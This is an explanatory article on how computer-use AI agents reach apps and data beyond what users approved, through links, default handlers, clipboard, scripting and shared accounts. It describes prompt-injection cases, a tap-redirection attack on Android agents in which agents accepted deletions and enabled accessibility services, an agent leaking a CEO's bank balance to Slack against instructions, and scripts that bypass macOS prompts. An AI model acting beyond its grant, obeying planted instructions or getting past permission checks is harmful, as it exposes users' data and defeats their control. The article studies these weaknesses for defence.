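# How AI agents reach apps the user never authorised, and what permissions could contain them

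## What an app permission covers and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions in software. To arrange a meeting, an agent might search the user's email, look for free times in a calendar, write an invitation and send it. Several companies sell agents that work in a user's own accounts and on the user's own computer, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. An agent with that much access can do damage, so these products rely on permission prompts, dialogs in which the user allows or refuses an action or access to something, often an app. As Anthropic says, an agent that is allowed to use only the email app can still affect more than email, though the user might assume otherwise.

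Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that Claude can open an app the user never approved. The page describes a feature that lets Claude use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Suppose Claude has permission to use an email app and clicks a link in a message. The link opens in Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it "can't stop the link from opening", because the operating system chooses which program opens a link.

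Blocking an app outright doesn't fully protect it either. Users of Claude's desktop app can add an app to a deny list, which stops Claude from working in it. But Anthropic notes in the documentation that Claude may still affect a denied app indirectly through what it does in an allowed one.

### Seeing, controlling and causing

"Allowing" an agent to use an app can mean three things: letting it see what the app displays, letting it control the app by clicking and typing, or letting it cause something to happen in the app by any means. Apple's macOS already separates the first two. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the user must grant Screen Recording before Claude can see the screen, and Accessibility before it can click, type and scroll. Neither permission covers what a click in one app causes in another.

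In the Chrome case, Claude can't see the window because it is hidden, and can't control Chrome because the user hasn't approved it. But Claude's click on a link still makes Chrome start and request a page, possibly with the user already signed in to the site. Many links only display something, but others confirm an address or accept an invitation as soon as the page loads. Hiding the window usefully keeps the page's contents from Claude, but it doesn't protect the site from Claude's click, and it prevents Claude from checking what the click did.

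When Claude works through the screen, Anthropic lets it look at browsers but not click or type in them, even after the user approves the browser. So the click in the email app has an effect in Chrome that Claude could not have produced directly, even if the user had approved Chrome.

OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the equivalent page for Codex, says that Codex can "see and take action only in the apps you allow", but also warns that the feature can affect apps and system settings outside the user's project. Both statements can be true only if "take action in" means direct control.

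### Three routes, three different checks

To reach a person's apps, Claude generally tries a connector first if one exists for the service, then a browser, then the screen.

A connector is a programmed link to a service such as Gmail or Google Calendar that lets the agent exchange requests and data without needing an app window. To set one up, the user signs in to Google and approves the access on Google's own page. This step uses the OAuth standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes OAuth as a way for outside software to get limited access to a web service on a user's behalf.

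Scopes, which are named permissions, set the limits. Google's Calendar scopes range from viewing events to seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access, which can include colleagues' calendars. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, uses separate Gmail scopes for reading mail, for changing drafts and labels, and for sending, and requests the last two only once an organisation's administrators have enabled those functions. Such scopes specify the service and the kind of operation, but not which event the agent may change or whom it may write to.

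The agent also has its own approval system on top of the scopes. By default, Claude asks the user before each action, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In Auto mode, Claude can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

In the browser, users mainly grant permission by website. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which Claude proposes a plan listing the sites it will visit and the approach it will follow. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it on its own, but asks again before steps such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Anthropic bars some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, even with the user's approval.

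Agents reach everything else through the screen, which is the broadest route. Companies use the term "computer use" for an agent operating a device through its screen, pointer and keyboard. Users approve this access app by app. Claude asks the first time it needs an app, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the approval normally lasts for the session. Anthropic says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", meaning no walled-off environment that would contain the results of a click.

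Because there are three units of approval, the same effect can face quite different checks. If Claude sends an email through the Gmail connector, the user is asked by default before the message goes out. If it sends the same email by clicking in a desktop mail program, the formal permission is the one the user gave for the program, perhaps an hour earlier. Claude's training to avoid risky operations still applies, as does a scan for planted instructions, but Anthropic describes neither as perfect.

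Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, treat this as a general weakness of agents that can switch between routes to the same result. In their example, an agent has permission to give someone read access to one code repository. A check runs when the agent does this through the graphical dialog. But a typed command reaches the same stored data through an unregistered path, so the check never runs. They argue that approval for one route shouldn't carry over to the other, even when both are checked against the same policy, because the two may fill in different default settings.

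In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found the same weakness in ChatGPT. In ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser, and ChatGPT freely took actions, such as accessing Gmail, that had needed permission in chat mode.

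### Grant, reach and the gap between them

The *grant* is the set of apps, data and actions that the user has approved for the agent. The *reach* is everything the agent's actions can affect, whether or not the user approved it. A *cross-app effect* is an effect in one app caused by an action the agent took in another. The user's concern is the part of the reach that lies outside the grant.

Let *A* be the set of actions that the permission system lets the agent take, and for each action *a* let *E(a)* be everything that changes as a result, in any app. The reach *R* is the union of *E(a)* over all *a* in *A*. Let *G* be the set of effects that the grant covers. The gap is then *R* \ *G*, the effects outside the grant. When the agent archives a message, *E(a)* includes only changes inside the email app. When it clicks a link, *E(a)* also includes Chrome starting and a request to a web server.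 A per-app prompt restricts *A* but does not directly restrict *E*, so the gap can remain even when the prompt works as intended.

*E* also depends on things that don't appear in any prompt, such as which programs the user has installed and which accounts are signed in. Two people can click the same "Allow" and give their agents very different reach. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents to work in, uses the term "ambient authority" for much of this: the agent often inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls. A desktop commonly holds browser cookies that keep the user signed in, access keys, private files and connections to a company's internal services, none of which the user put there for the agent.

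The gap measures how much depends on luck, or on the agent's judgment, after the permission checks. It doesn't measure harm, because someone who asks an agent to open a link presumably wants it open, and Chrome is a fine place to open it.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gave a closely related computer security failure its name in 1988. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging output.

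SYSX also contained the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler opened it for the user under its own licence.

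Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. Making the compiler refuse all file names in other directories would break a useful function, and forbidding only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler a licence for another purpose. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own licence, and the lack of a way to specify which one to use for a given file. His solution is the *capability*, a token that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing records could not direct output there.

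The Chrome case has the same structure, with the agent in place of the Tymshare user. Claude has no permission for Chrome. When it clicks a link in the email app, the app passes the link to the operating system, which opens Chrome because programs running for this user may open links. Nothing checks whether the request began with the agent. Under Hardy's scheme, the email app would have to use a capability for Chrome that came from Claude. Claude has none, so the link would not open.

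The agent itself can also be the deputy. It holds the user's authority through signed-in accounts and approved apps, and it takes its directions from text, some of it from the user and some from emails, web pages and shared documents that other people wrote. Hardy's compiler had its two purposes in separate pieces of code, whereas a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one continuous text.

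That makes *prompt injection* possible, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Programmers could prevent older injection attacks, such as those on databases, by making the software keep data and commands strictly separate. Current language models don't enforce that separation inside a prompt, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks the risk may never be fully removed.

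The software around the model often does little to help. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but by default none has a fixed check that the user or operator authorised a particular call and the values in it. In a test with a simulated merchant account, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a model output that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out. The agent had permission to use the payout tool, and the account number was in the right format.

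### Side effects, model errors and attackers

An agent's action can take effect in an unapproved app for three reasons, which the link in the email can illustrate. The user may have asked Claude to open the link, in which case opening Chrome is an ordinary side effect of doing the task correctly. Claude may have misread the task and clicked a link it had no reason to touch, which is a model error. Or the sender may have planted text in the email that led Claude to click, which is an attack. These cases need different remedies, even if the same thing happens in Chrome each time.

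Computer-use agents make many harmful errors even when nobody is attacking them. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies this kind of unsafe behaviour, and its categories include sending sensitive data to the wrong recipient through an app's own sharing function, messaging a contact without authority and weakening an app's security settings. Better models should reduce these errors, since an agent that never misread a task would do none of these things by mistake.

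Better models help against attackers but have not been enough. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models that faced planted instructions presented as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. These were attempts in a sandbox that blocked any real damage, and individual models varied widely. One flagship, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted the action. That is encouraging, but a test with a fixed set of attacks can't establish how the model would fare against someone who keeps trying new ones.

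Side effects don't come from misbehaviour that training could remove. A model that follows a link in an email exactly as the user asked will still open Chrome. A model could sometimes foresee this and ask first, but it would need to know how the computer handles links, which accounts are signed in and what the site does when the page loads. Much of this isn't visible from inside the email app. The user would also be relying on the model's foresight, which a permission is supposed to make unnecessary.

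Research on permissions has mostly not addressed the agent that does only what it was told and opens Chrome anyway. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, six define no threat model, and nearly all assume that the danger is an agent misled by prompt injection or its own hallucinations. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer. According to the paper, existing systems usually control an agent's tools, the values it passes to them, the resources it touches or its permissions at a service. The study instead had people without a professional software background write plain-language rules about consequences, which are the right thing to regulate if the trouble lies in *E* and not in *A*. But its simulated agent goes beyond what the user asked for, so the study doesn't test the obedient agent either.

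## How links and files open other apps

Apps leave links to the operating system, so they do not each need their own browser, calendar and map. As a result, software written long before AI agents determines much of what an agent can reach by clicking.

### From the click to the other app

Every link starts with a *scheme*, the part before the first colon, which shows what kind of address follows. Web links start with `https:`, for instance, and links to email addresses with `mailto:`. When someone installs an app, the operating system records which schemes and file types the app can open. On a Mac, a system component called Launch Services keeps these records in a database.

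Apple's *Launch Services Concepts*, an archived guide from 2013, explains how the system picks an app to open a link. If the user has chosen an app for the link's scheme, Launch Services uses it. Otherwise it finds every app that claims the scheme and applies preferences, such as favouring an app on the startup disk over one on another disk. If several candidates remain, it picks one "in an unspecified manner". Launch Services then starts the selected app, called the *default handler*, or brings it to the front if it is already running, and sends it the address.

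Files work in almost the same way. The system uses the filename extension or other type information instead of the scheme, and the user can choose a handler for a single file as well as for a whole type.

For an agent that has permission to use only the email app, the steps are:

| Step | Who decides | Is the user asked? | Does the agent's permission check apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent clicks the link | The agent | Only if the email app still needs approval | Yes, because the click is in the email app |
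| The email app passes the address on | The email app's code | Rarely | No |
| The system picks a handler | The user's earlier choice, or the system's rules | On some systems, if several apps qualify | No |
| The handler starts | The operating system | Sometimes on Windows, otherwise rarely | No, though the product may hide the window |
| The handler acts on the address | The handler and any website it contacts | Depends on the app and the site | No |

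Claude asks the user before opening a link for an app embedded in its chat window, according to Anthropic's *Opening external links from MCP Apps*, but a separate email program sends its links straight to the operating system.

Microsoft tries to keep a person involved when an app opens a link. Under the rules in its *Launch the default Windows app for a URI*, the app must be visible and the user "must always take some action" to start the launch. An agent's click meets that requirement, since an email app normally treats it like a person's. The user may not be watching when the agent clicks. On macOS 15 and later, Anthropic's Claude works in background windows by default so that the user can do something else.

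A dialog from the operating system doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision, because an agent that can click in the dialog can answer it itself.

When the email app opens a link, the Windows function it calls returns only whether the handler started, according to Microsoft's *Launcher.LaunchUriAsync Method*. An agent that can't see the handler's window therefore can't find out the outcome from the email app either.

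### What different links open

On Windows the user generally decides which app opens a link, with some exceptions. When several apps have registered for a scheme, the app opening the link can recommend one of them, and Windows will use it if it's installed. Links that start with `microsoft-edge:` open Edge whatever default browser the user has set. If someone makes Firefox the default and stays signed in to work accounts only in Edge, an agent that clicks one of these links could still open Edge.

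A `mailto:` link is one of the safer kinds. It opens a new message with the recipient filled in, and the email app doesn't send it until someone presses Send.

Calendar files, which end in `.ics`, contain events in a format that most calendar programs can read. Opening one from an email starts the default calendar program, which typically offers to add the events. Calendar subscriptions often use links that start with `webcal:`. Once someone accepts a subscription, the calendar program keeps fetching new versions, so the publisher can add or move events weeks later.

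Opening a meeting link from an email can start two apps in a row. The link is usually an ordinary web address, so the browser opens first. The page then tries to open the meeting app through a URL scheme that the app has registered. Browsers usually prompt the user before opening the meeting app, but they may offer to remember the answer.

Any app can define its own scheme. Apple's *Defining a custom URL scheme for your app* gives the example of a photo app whose links specify an album and a picture to show. A link like this, which opens an app at a particular screen or action, is called a *deep link*. But an app can't reserve a scheme for itself. If two iPhone apps register the same one, Apple doesn't define which app opens, and there is no setting to change which one does.

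To stop apps from taking each other's links, Apple and Google introduced web links that the system verifies, called universal links by Apple and App Links by Google. According to Google's *About App Links*, the developer first lists the web addresses that the app handles. When the user installs the app, Android downloads a file from the website and checks that it contains the fingerprint of the app's signing certificate. After that, tapping a matching link opens the app without showing a dialog to choose an app. Apple's *Supporting universal links in your app* also requires a two-way association between the app and the website.

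Verification makes it much more certain which app will open, but removes a question that might have alerted the user to what the agent was doing.

The same verified link can still have different effects on two phones, because it opens the website if the app isn't installed. On an iPhone, the result can also depend on where the link appears. According to CodePath, a coding education organisation, a link tapped on a website in Safari stays in Safari if it leads to the same domain, but opens the app if it leads to a different one.

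Since Android 15, a website can also change which of its links open in an app after the user has installed the app. Android periodically fetches the website's file again, so a shop could make its sale pages open in its app without releasing an update. The file can't add addresses beyond those the developer listed in the app, but Google advises developers to make that list as broad as possible. What an agent can reach on the phone can therefore change even if its permissions and the installed apps stay the same.

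Android opens links using a more general mechanism called an *intent*, a message that requests an action from part of an app. As Google's *Intents and intent filters* explains, an explicit intent names the component that should receive it. An implicit intent gives only the action, such as viewing or sharing, and usually some data. Android compares it with the requests that each installed app has declared it can handle. If only one app matches, it opens at once and the user doesn't get to choose. If several match, the user gets a list and can make one of them the default.

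Intents can also give the receiving app access to a file. When an app shares a file through Android's standard sharing action, the system currently lets the receiving app read and write that file automatically. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, Android 18 will end this automatic access, and the sharing app will have to grant it explicitly.

### Whose authority the other app uses

Once the handler has the link, it acts with its own permissions and accounts. The link supplies data but doesn't limit what the handler may do. Chrome, for example, normally sends a site's cookies with its request for a page, whether a person or an agent caused Chrome to start, so the website treats the request as coming from the signed-in user.

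The handler also has little way to find out who is behind the request. Microsoft's *Handle URI activation* says that Windows gives developers no reliable way to verify which program sent a link. An iPhone app can look up which app opened it, though Apple's sample code allows for the sender being unknown. If an agent clicked a link in the email app, even a correct result would identify only the email app, because that is the app that opened the link.

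Apple and Microsoft therefore ask the developers of the receiving app to be careful. Microsoft tells them never to delete files, change account data or send messages solely because of what a link contains. Apple warns against letting other apps directly delete content or access sensitive information through a link. Developers don't always follow this advice. HackTricks' *iOS Custom URI Handlers / Deeplinks / Custom Schemes*, a page in a security wiki, mentions a flaw in Skype's mobile app that let links start calls without permission.

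### Three links in one inbox

Suppose Lena lets an agent use her email app and nothing else. Her default browser is Chrome, where she is signed in to her work accounts.

Lena asks the agent when her dentist is open on Friday. An email from the dentist links to a page of opening hours, and the agent clicks the link. Chrome opens a tab and requests the page, the dentist's server logs the visit, and Chrome adds the page to its history. These are cross-app effects, but Lena wouldn't mind any of them. A product whose permission system hides Chrome from the agent, as Claude's does, gets in her way because the agent can't read the opening hours.

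Next, Lena asks the agent to prepare a registration form for a conference dinner so that she can check it. Adding `?name=Lena&diet=coeliac` to the end of the form's address fills in two fields when the page loads. The agent finds Lena's diagnosis in an old email, writes the completed address into a draft message and clicks it. Chrome opens the form with her details filled in, and Lena can check them before she presses Submit. But the organisers' server received the diagnosis as soon as Chrome requested the page, and may have kept it in a log. This would have happened even if the window had been hidden.

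This is an ordinary side effect if Lena wanted to share the diagnosis, and a model error if she did not. An attacker could use the same path by planting instructions that lead the agent to put private data into an address on the attacker's server. The email app's permission treats a link that arrived in a message the same as one the agent wrote.

Finally, Lena asks the agent to summarise her team's expense claims. The expenses system sends her an email about each claim, with one link to view it and another to approve it. The agent clicks an approval link by mistake. Chrome sends the request with Lena's cookies, so the expenses site treats it as hers and approves the claim for payment. The agent had no permission to use Chrome or the expenses system. A confirmation page on the site would have prevented the accidental approval.

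The web's own rules discourage links like that one. Under HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, an ordinary page request shouldn't ask the server to change anything, but each site chooses whether to comply. Well before AI agents, mail software sometimes fetched unsubscribe links automatically and removed people from mailing lists by accident. Levine and Herkula wrote RFC 8058, a 2017 internet standard for one-click unsubscribing, to address this problem.

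A per-app permission check treats all three of the agent's clicks alike. A program that inspected the addresses could have spotted the diagnosis in the second one if it was in plain text. It couldn't reliably have identified the third as an approval, because approval links often contain just a long code that only the site can interpret.

### What researchers found before agents

Related problems also occur on phones, where each app has its own permissions. In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when an app that has a permission performs a task for an app that lacks it. They found 15 weaknesses of this kind in five of Android's core system apps. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with a phone permission in place of the compiler's licence.

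Felt and colleagues' remedy, IPC (inter-process communication) Inspection, reduces an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged app. They built it for Android and for a browser, and it prevented the attacks they had found in the system apps. In Lena's expenses example, the same approach would make Chrome open the link without her signed-in session, so the claim would stay unapproved. But links that need her session would also fail, even when she had asked the agent to open them.

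The system would also have to trace the email app's request back to the agent. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* addresses part of this problem by linking the messages between apps, so that a monitor can check the whole chain of calls. But a chain that started with the email app would leave out the agent, unless the system also recorded who had clicked.

In *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android* (2011), Chin and colleagues examined 20 apps and found 34 exploitable weaknesses in how they exchanged messages with other apps. Twelve of the apps had at least one. Malicious apps could intercept implicit intents or send forged ones. Google still warns developers that if an app puts a login token in an address and sends it in an implicit intent, any app that has declared that it handles that kind of request can read the token.

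Apple's systems had similar problems. Xing and colleagues showed in *Cracking App Isolation on Apple* (2015) that malicious apps could steal passwords and tokens through several channels between apps on macOS and iOS, including URL schemes. Paganini reported in *iOS URL Scheme expose users to App-in-the-Middle attack* (2019) that the security company Trend Micro had devised another way for a malicious iPhone app to steal other apps' data through custom URL schemes.

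Verified links often failed to fix this at first. In *Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that only 194 of 8,878 apps using App Links passed verification. The rest failed because developers had set it up incorrectly or not at all. The researchers also found more hijacking cases among App Links than among the older scheme links, and many of the cases targeted popular sites such as social networks.

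Google has since tightened Android. Before Android 12, a component that declared which intents it accepted was open to other apps by default, according to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. Developers now have to state whether such a component is open to other apps. Android 12 also began sending ordinary web links to a browser unless they are verified App Links, so an app can no longer join the list of apps a user can choose from merely by claiming somebody else's web address.

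Android 15 and 16 added further checks on intents, some of which apply only if the receiving app's developer turns them on. Android 16 also protects by default against *intent redirection*, in which an attacker gets an app to launch an intent the attacker chose, with the app's own authority. Google's *Intent redirection* explains that apps can opt out if the protection interferes with legitimate use.

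When one app needs to lend another its authority, it can use Android's *pending intent*. The first app prepares a request and gives it to the second, which can launch it under the first app's identity. This comes close to Hardy's capability, since the authority is attached to the particular request.

Most of these changes make it harder for a malicious app to intercept a link or forge a request. They wouldn't have stopped the approval of the expense claim, because the link was genuine, Chrome was the right app to open it, and Lena was signed in. Some phone agents have also brought back older weaknesses. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found open-source agents using Android broadcasts that don't authenticate the apps involved.

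*URI/File Type Permissions*, an early design document for the Linux desktop environment GNOME, considers a more direct approach. It aims to stop third-party apps from opening links without the user's consent, but also to avoid asking for consent more often than necessary. These aims are hard to reconcile because people follow links all day.

### When the default app changes

Suppose Lena installs Firefox and makes it her default browser, but hasn't signed in to anything there yet. If the agent clicks the approval link, it gets a login page and the claim stays unapproved. Once she signs in to the expenses system in Firefox, the agent can approve claims by accident again. Lena never changed the agent's permissions. In the earlier notation, *A* stayed the same while *E(a)* changed for every click on a web link.

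A malicious default handler would be far worse, because it would receive every address of the type it handles that the user or the agent opened, including any login tokens or personal details inside.

For years, Apple has protected the default browser by asking the user before another program can change it. Ctrl blog's *New default browser setting protection in MacOS* explains that macOS intercepts the program's attempt to replace the `http:` handler and shows a dialog. According to the dialog text a developer quotes in *How do I know if the user agreed to change their default browser?*, the default browser opens for links in "email messages, documents, and other apps". This wording describes a cross-app effect clearly.

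Apple left other defaults less protected until macOS 26.4, released in March 2026. Scripting OS X's *macOS 26.4 brings more default app confirmation prompts* reports that programs could previously change the default app for file types, and for schemes other than web links, without asking the user. From 26.4, macOS prompts the user to choose "Use" or "Keep" when a program tries to change the default for any file type. The article is less clear about whether schemes such as `mailto:` now get the same protection.

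Each change to a default handler brings its own prompt, so a script that sets the defaults for twenty file types triggers twenty prompts. If the user ignores one, the script can wait indefinitely. Sandboxed apps, which have restricted access to the rest of the Mac, can't change default handlers, according to *Default Handler 1.0* (2024).

The prompts should help if an agent runs a script that changes the defaults, whether by mistake or because of an attack. However, Scripting OS X describes scripts that bypass the prompts by editing the Launch Services settings directly. These scripts generally work reliably only early in the setup of a Mac, and they need a logout or restart.

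An agent working through the screen has an easier way to change the default app for a file type. Users can still do this in the Finder's Info window without an extra prompt, presumably because Apple treats the click there as the user's decision. An agent with permission to use the Finder could make the same click. Every file of that type would then open in the new app, including attachments the agent opens from the email app.

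## Shared screens, files, accounts and conversations

Apps can also affect one another without being linked. Programs on the same computer share a clipboard, a file system and a screen, and many use the same online accounts. If an agent changes one of these while working in an approved app, the change reaches every other program that uses it.

### Tools that every program uses

The clipboard holds whatever the user or the agent last copied, and almost any program can paste it. Suppose Lena is writing a letter to a client while her agent works in the email app. The agent copies a colleague's salary from a message. Lena presses Paste, expecting the client's address she copied a minute ago, and the salary appears in her letter. The agent has affected the letter without using her word processor, which it had no permission to use.

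Data can also flow from other apps to the agent. If Lena has just copied a password from her password manager, an agent that pastes into an email draft gets the password, even though she never approved the password manager. With Apple's Universal Clipboard, which shares copied text between a person's devices, the password could even come from her phone.

Anthropic treats clipboard access as an extra permission, which Claude requests in the same prompt as access to the app. So the user learns that Claude may use the clipboard, but can't know what will be on it an hour later.

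Files connect more programs than the clipboard does, and for longer. Suppose Lena asks the agent to delete old drafts from a project folder, and it uses Finder, the Mac's file manager. She shares the folder with colleagues through a service like Dropbox, so the drafts disappear from their computers too. This is an ordinary side effect, because Lena approved Finder and asked for the deletion, but she may not have thought about her colleagues. Other programs also respond to changed files. A spreadsheet may take its figures from another file, and a photo program may import every picture added to a certain folder.

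Some files make the computer run programs. When a user logs in, macOS starts programs specified by settings files in certain folders. If the agent adds a file there, macOS can start a program the next day, after the agent's session and permissions have ended. Recent versions of macOS notify the user about such additions but usually don't block them.

Anthropic adds a warning to the permission prompt for three kinds of app with especially broad reach:

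| App | Anthropic's warning |
|---|---|
| Terminal, VS Code and similar programs | "Equivalent to shell access" |
| Finder | "Can read or write any file" |
| System Settings | "Can change system settings" |

A terminal gives an agent access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The agent can then delete files, send data over the internet and start other programs, so approving a terminal comes close to approving everything the user can do on the computer without entering a password. System Settings is also risky, because a change there, such as a new default browser, can alter what the agent's clicks do in every other app.

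When Claude works through the screen, Anthropic lets it click in terminals and code editors but not type. Claude can still run whatever code is open in many editors by clicking a Run button. Claude Code also has a separate tool for running commands, which Anthropic can sandbox, so the ban on typing mostly steers Claude to a tool with better controls.

The warnings are useful because they describe what an app lets the agent reach, which a user might not guess from a name like "Finder". But they cover only apps whose broad reach is obvious to a programmer. Email apps get no warning, even though a click in Lena's email app could approve an expense claim.

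*Scripting* lets one program send commands to another without using the other program's windows. On a Mac, a short script can tell Mail to send a message or Calendar to delete an event. Scripts on Windows can control Outlook and Excel similarly. The first time one program tries to control another, macOS asks the user for permission and then remembers the answer for that pair of programs.

If an agent runs a script in the terminal, macOS generally treats the terminal as the sender. Suppose Lena let her terminal control Calendar two years ago, for a script of her own. The agent's script can now delete her events without a new dialog. As with Hardy's compiler, the terminal is using a permission that Lena gave it for something else. A per-app check would show only that the agent used the terminal.

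*Accessibility access* was designed for people who can't easily use a screen, mouse or keyboard. It lets programs such as screen readers read the text in other programs' windows and press their buttons. Agents use the same access to click and type. On a Mac, a program with this permission can read and control nearly every app, so Anthropic's software, not macOS, restricts the agent to approved apps. If that software mistakenly allowed a click in an unapproved app, macOS would usually carry it out.

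Other programs may share the agent's macOS permission to record the screen. Anthropic tells people who use Claude from the command line to check that their terminal program appears in the Mac's Screen Recording list. Once the terminal has this permission, other programs started from it can generally record the screen too.

### Taps that land in the wrong app

An agent that works through the screen takes a screenshot, decides what to do and then clicks or taps. The decision can take several seconds, and the screen may change in the meantime. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to tap a button to send a message when a phone call comes in, and the tap answers the call instead.

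Nobody attacked this agent, and its decision was correct for the screen it had seen. The mistake happened because Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen when the tap arrives, and the agents Qian and colleagues studied didn't check which app would receive the tap. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw, which means that something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

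An attacker can cause the change deliberately. Qian and colleagues modified an ordinary open-source app to do this, without giving it any of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as sending text messages. The attack begins when the user asks the agent to do something in that app, such as write a note. The app shows a harmless button, waits for the agent to take its screenshot and then opens a second app, which has a sensitive button in the same place. The agent taps where it had planned to, which might buy something in a shopping app.

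The attacker needs to know where the sensitive button will be and roughly how long the agent takes to decide. The researchers worked out both beforehand on a similar phone. Each agent's timing was fairly stable across tasks, so the malicious app didn't need to monitor the agent during the attack.

The tests covered six open-source Android agents and 15 attack tasks, including sending a text message, uninstalling an app and deleting all files. Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six. Longer tasks were harder, but at least ten of the 15 still succeeded against each agent.

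| Agent | Average seconds between screenshot and tap | Attacks that succeeded, out of 15 | Deletion dialogs accepted after an unrelated screen, out of 10 | Deletion dialogs accepted after a message about a full cache, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 11.0 to 15.4 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Droidrun | 11.0 to 12.0 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| mobile-use | 9.9 to 11.2 | 14 (1 not possible) | 1 | 4 |
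| AppAgent | Not reported | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| mobiagent | 5.5 to 5.6 | 13 (1 not possible) | 0 | 6 |
| AutoGLM | 4.2 to 5.2 | 13 | 0 | 10 |

The longer attacks exploited the agents' tendency to retry. After a misdirected tap, an agent typically noticed it was in the wrong app and went back to the first one to try again, which let the malicious app set up the next tap. Android kept the second app's screen as the agent had left it, so the attack could continue from there.

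When a confirmation dialog asked whether to delete all the selected files, the agents refused in 59 of 60 trials, because deleting files had nothing to do with their task. When the malicious app first showed a message saying that its cache was full and needed cleaning, the agents accepted the deletion in 34 of 60 trials. Any app might display such a message, so a filter for suspicious instructions would probably miss it.

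Some agents helped the attack more than the researchers had planned. Once the malicious app had opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often completed the remaining steps to authorise an accessibility service, reasoning that the app needed it. This is particularly serious because the service can keep operating other apps after the agent has finished.

Limiting the agents to certain apps also made the attack easier. A restricted agent treated the unexpected app as an error and returned to the malicious one by the quickest route, which made the next step more reliable. So the restriction affected the agent's plan but didn't control where its taps landed.

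Software that checked the front app immediately before each tap should do better. It could compare that app with the one in the screenshot and cancel the tap if they differed. A list of approved apps wouldn't be enough, because the user might have approved both the notes app and the shopping app. Comparing the apps would still leave a brief gap between the check and the tap, and it would miss a button that moved within the same app. Qian and colleagues didn't test a defence.

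Their experiments covered open-source agents, most of which used the same model. The attack needs the user to install a malicious app and then send the agent into it. For the longer attacks, the researchers chose target apps because they keep their place in the background. Faster models would leave less time for the switch, but Qian and colleagues point out that making an agent think for longer as a safety measure gives the attacker more time.

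### Accounts that several agents share

In October 2026 Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, described in Business Insider how an agent had told his colleagues what was in his bank account. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells the story. Mac had set up a "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his personal finances. He gave it read-only access to his accounts and told it to report only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", his group chat with his agents.

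On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack. It listed his bank balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month. The company's head of product messaged Mac, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance. Mac then disconnected his Google account, calendars, banking and payments from the agents.

Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, but all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the product as Grok Bot and reports that the agents shared one cloud computer. SpaceXAI, the product's maker, advertises this shared computer in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), which says the bots can use it to sign in to apps and websites and keep working while the user is away.

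Mac had told the CFO agent to report only in the private chat, so its post to Slack was a model error. Heaton writes that the agent "did what it was told and picked the wrong destination", but only the second half of that is right. The shared connections made the error much worse. If the agent had been able to reach only the bank and the private chat, it could not have posted to Slack even if it had confused the two names.

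The bank allowed the agents to read but not to pay, and Mac had deliberately connected Slack for another agent. Each permission looked reasonable by itself, so a check on either app would have found nothing wrong. But an agent that can read in one place and write in another can carry information between them.

The number of such routes grows faster than the number of permissions. If agents can read and write in *k* services, there are *k*(*k* − 1) routes between them, so a user who connects five services approves five connections and creates 20 routes. Making a service read-only removes only the routes that lead into it, which is why it protected Mac's money but didn't keep his balance private.

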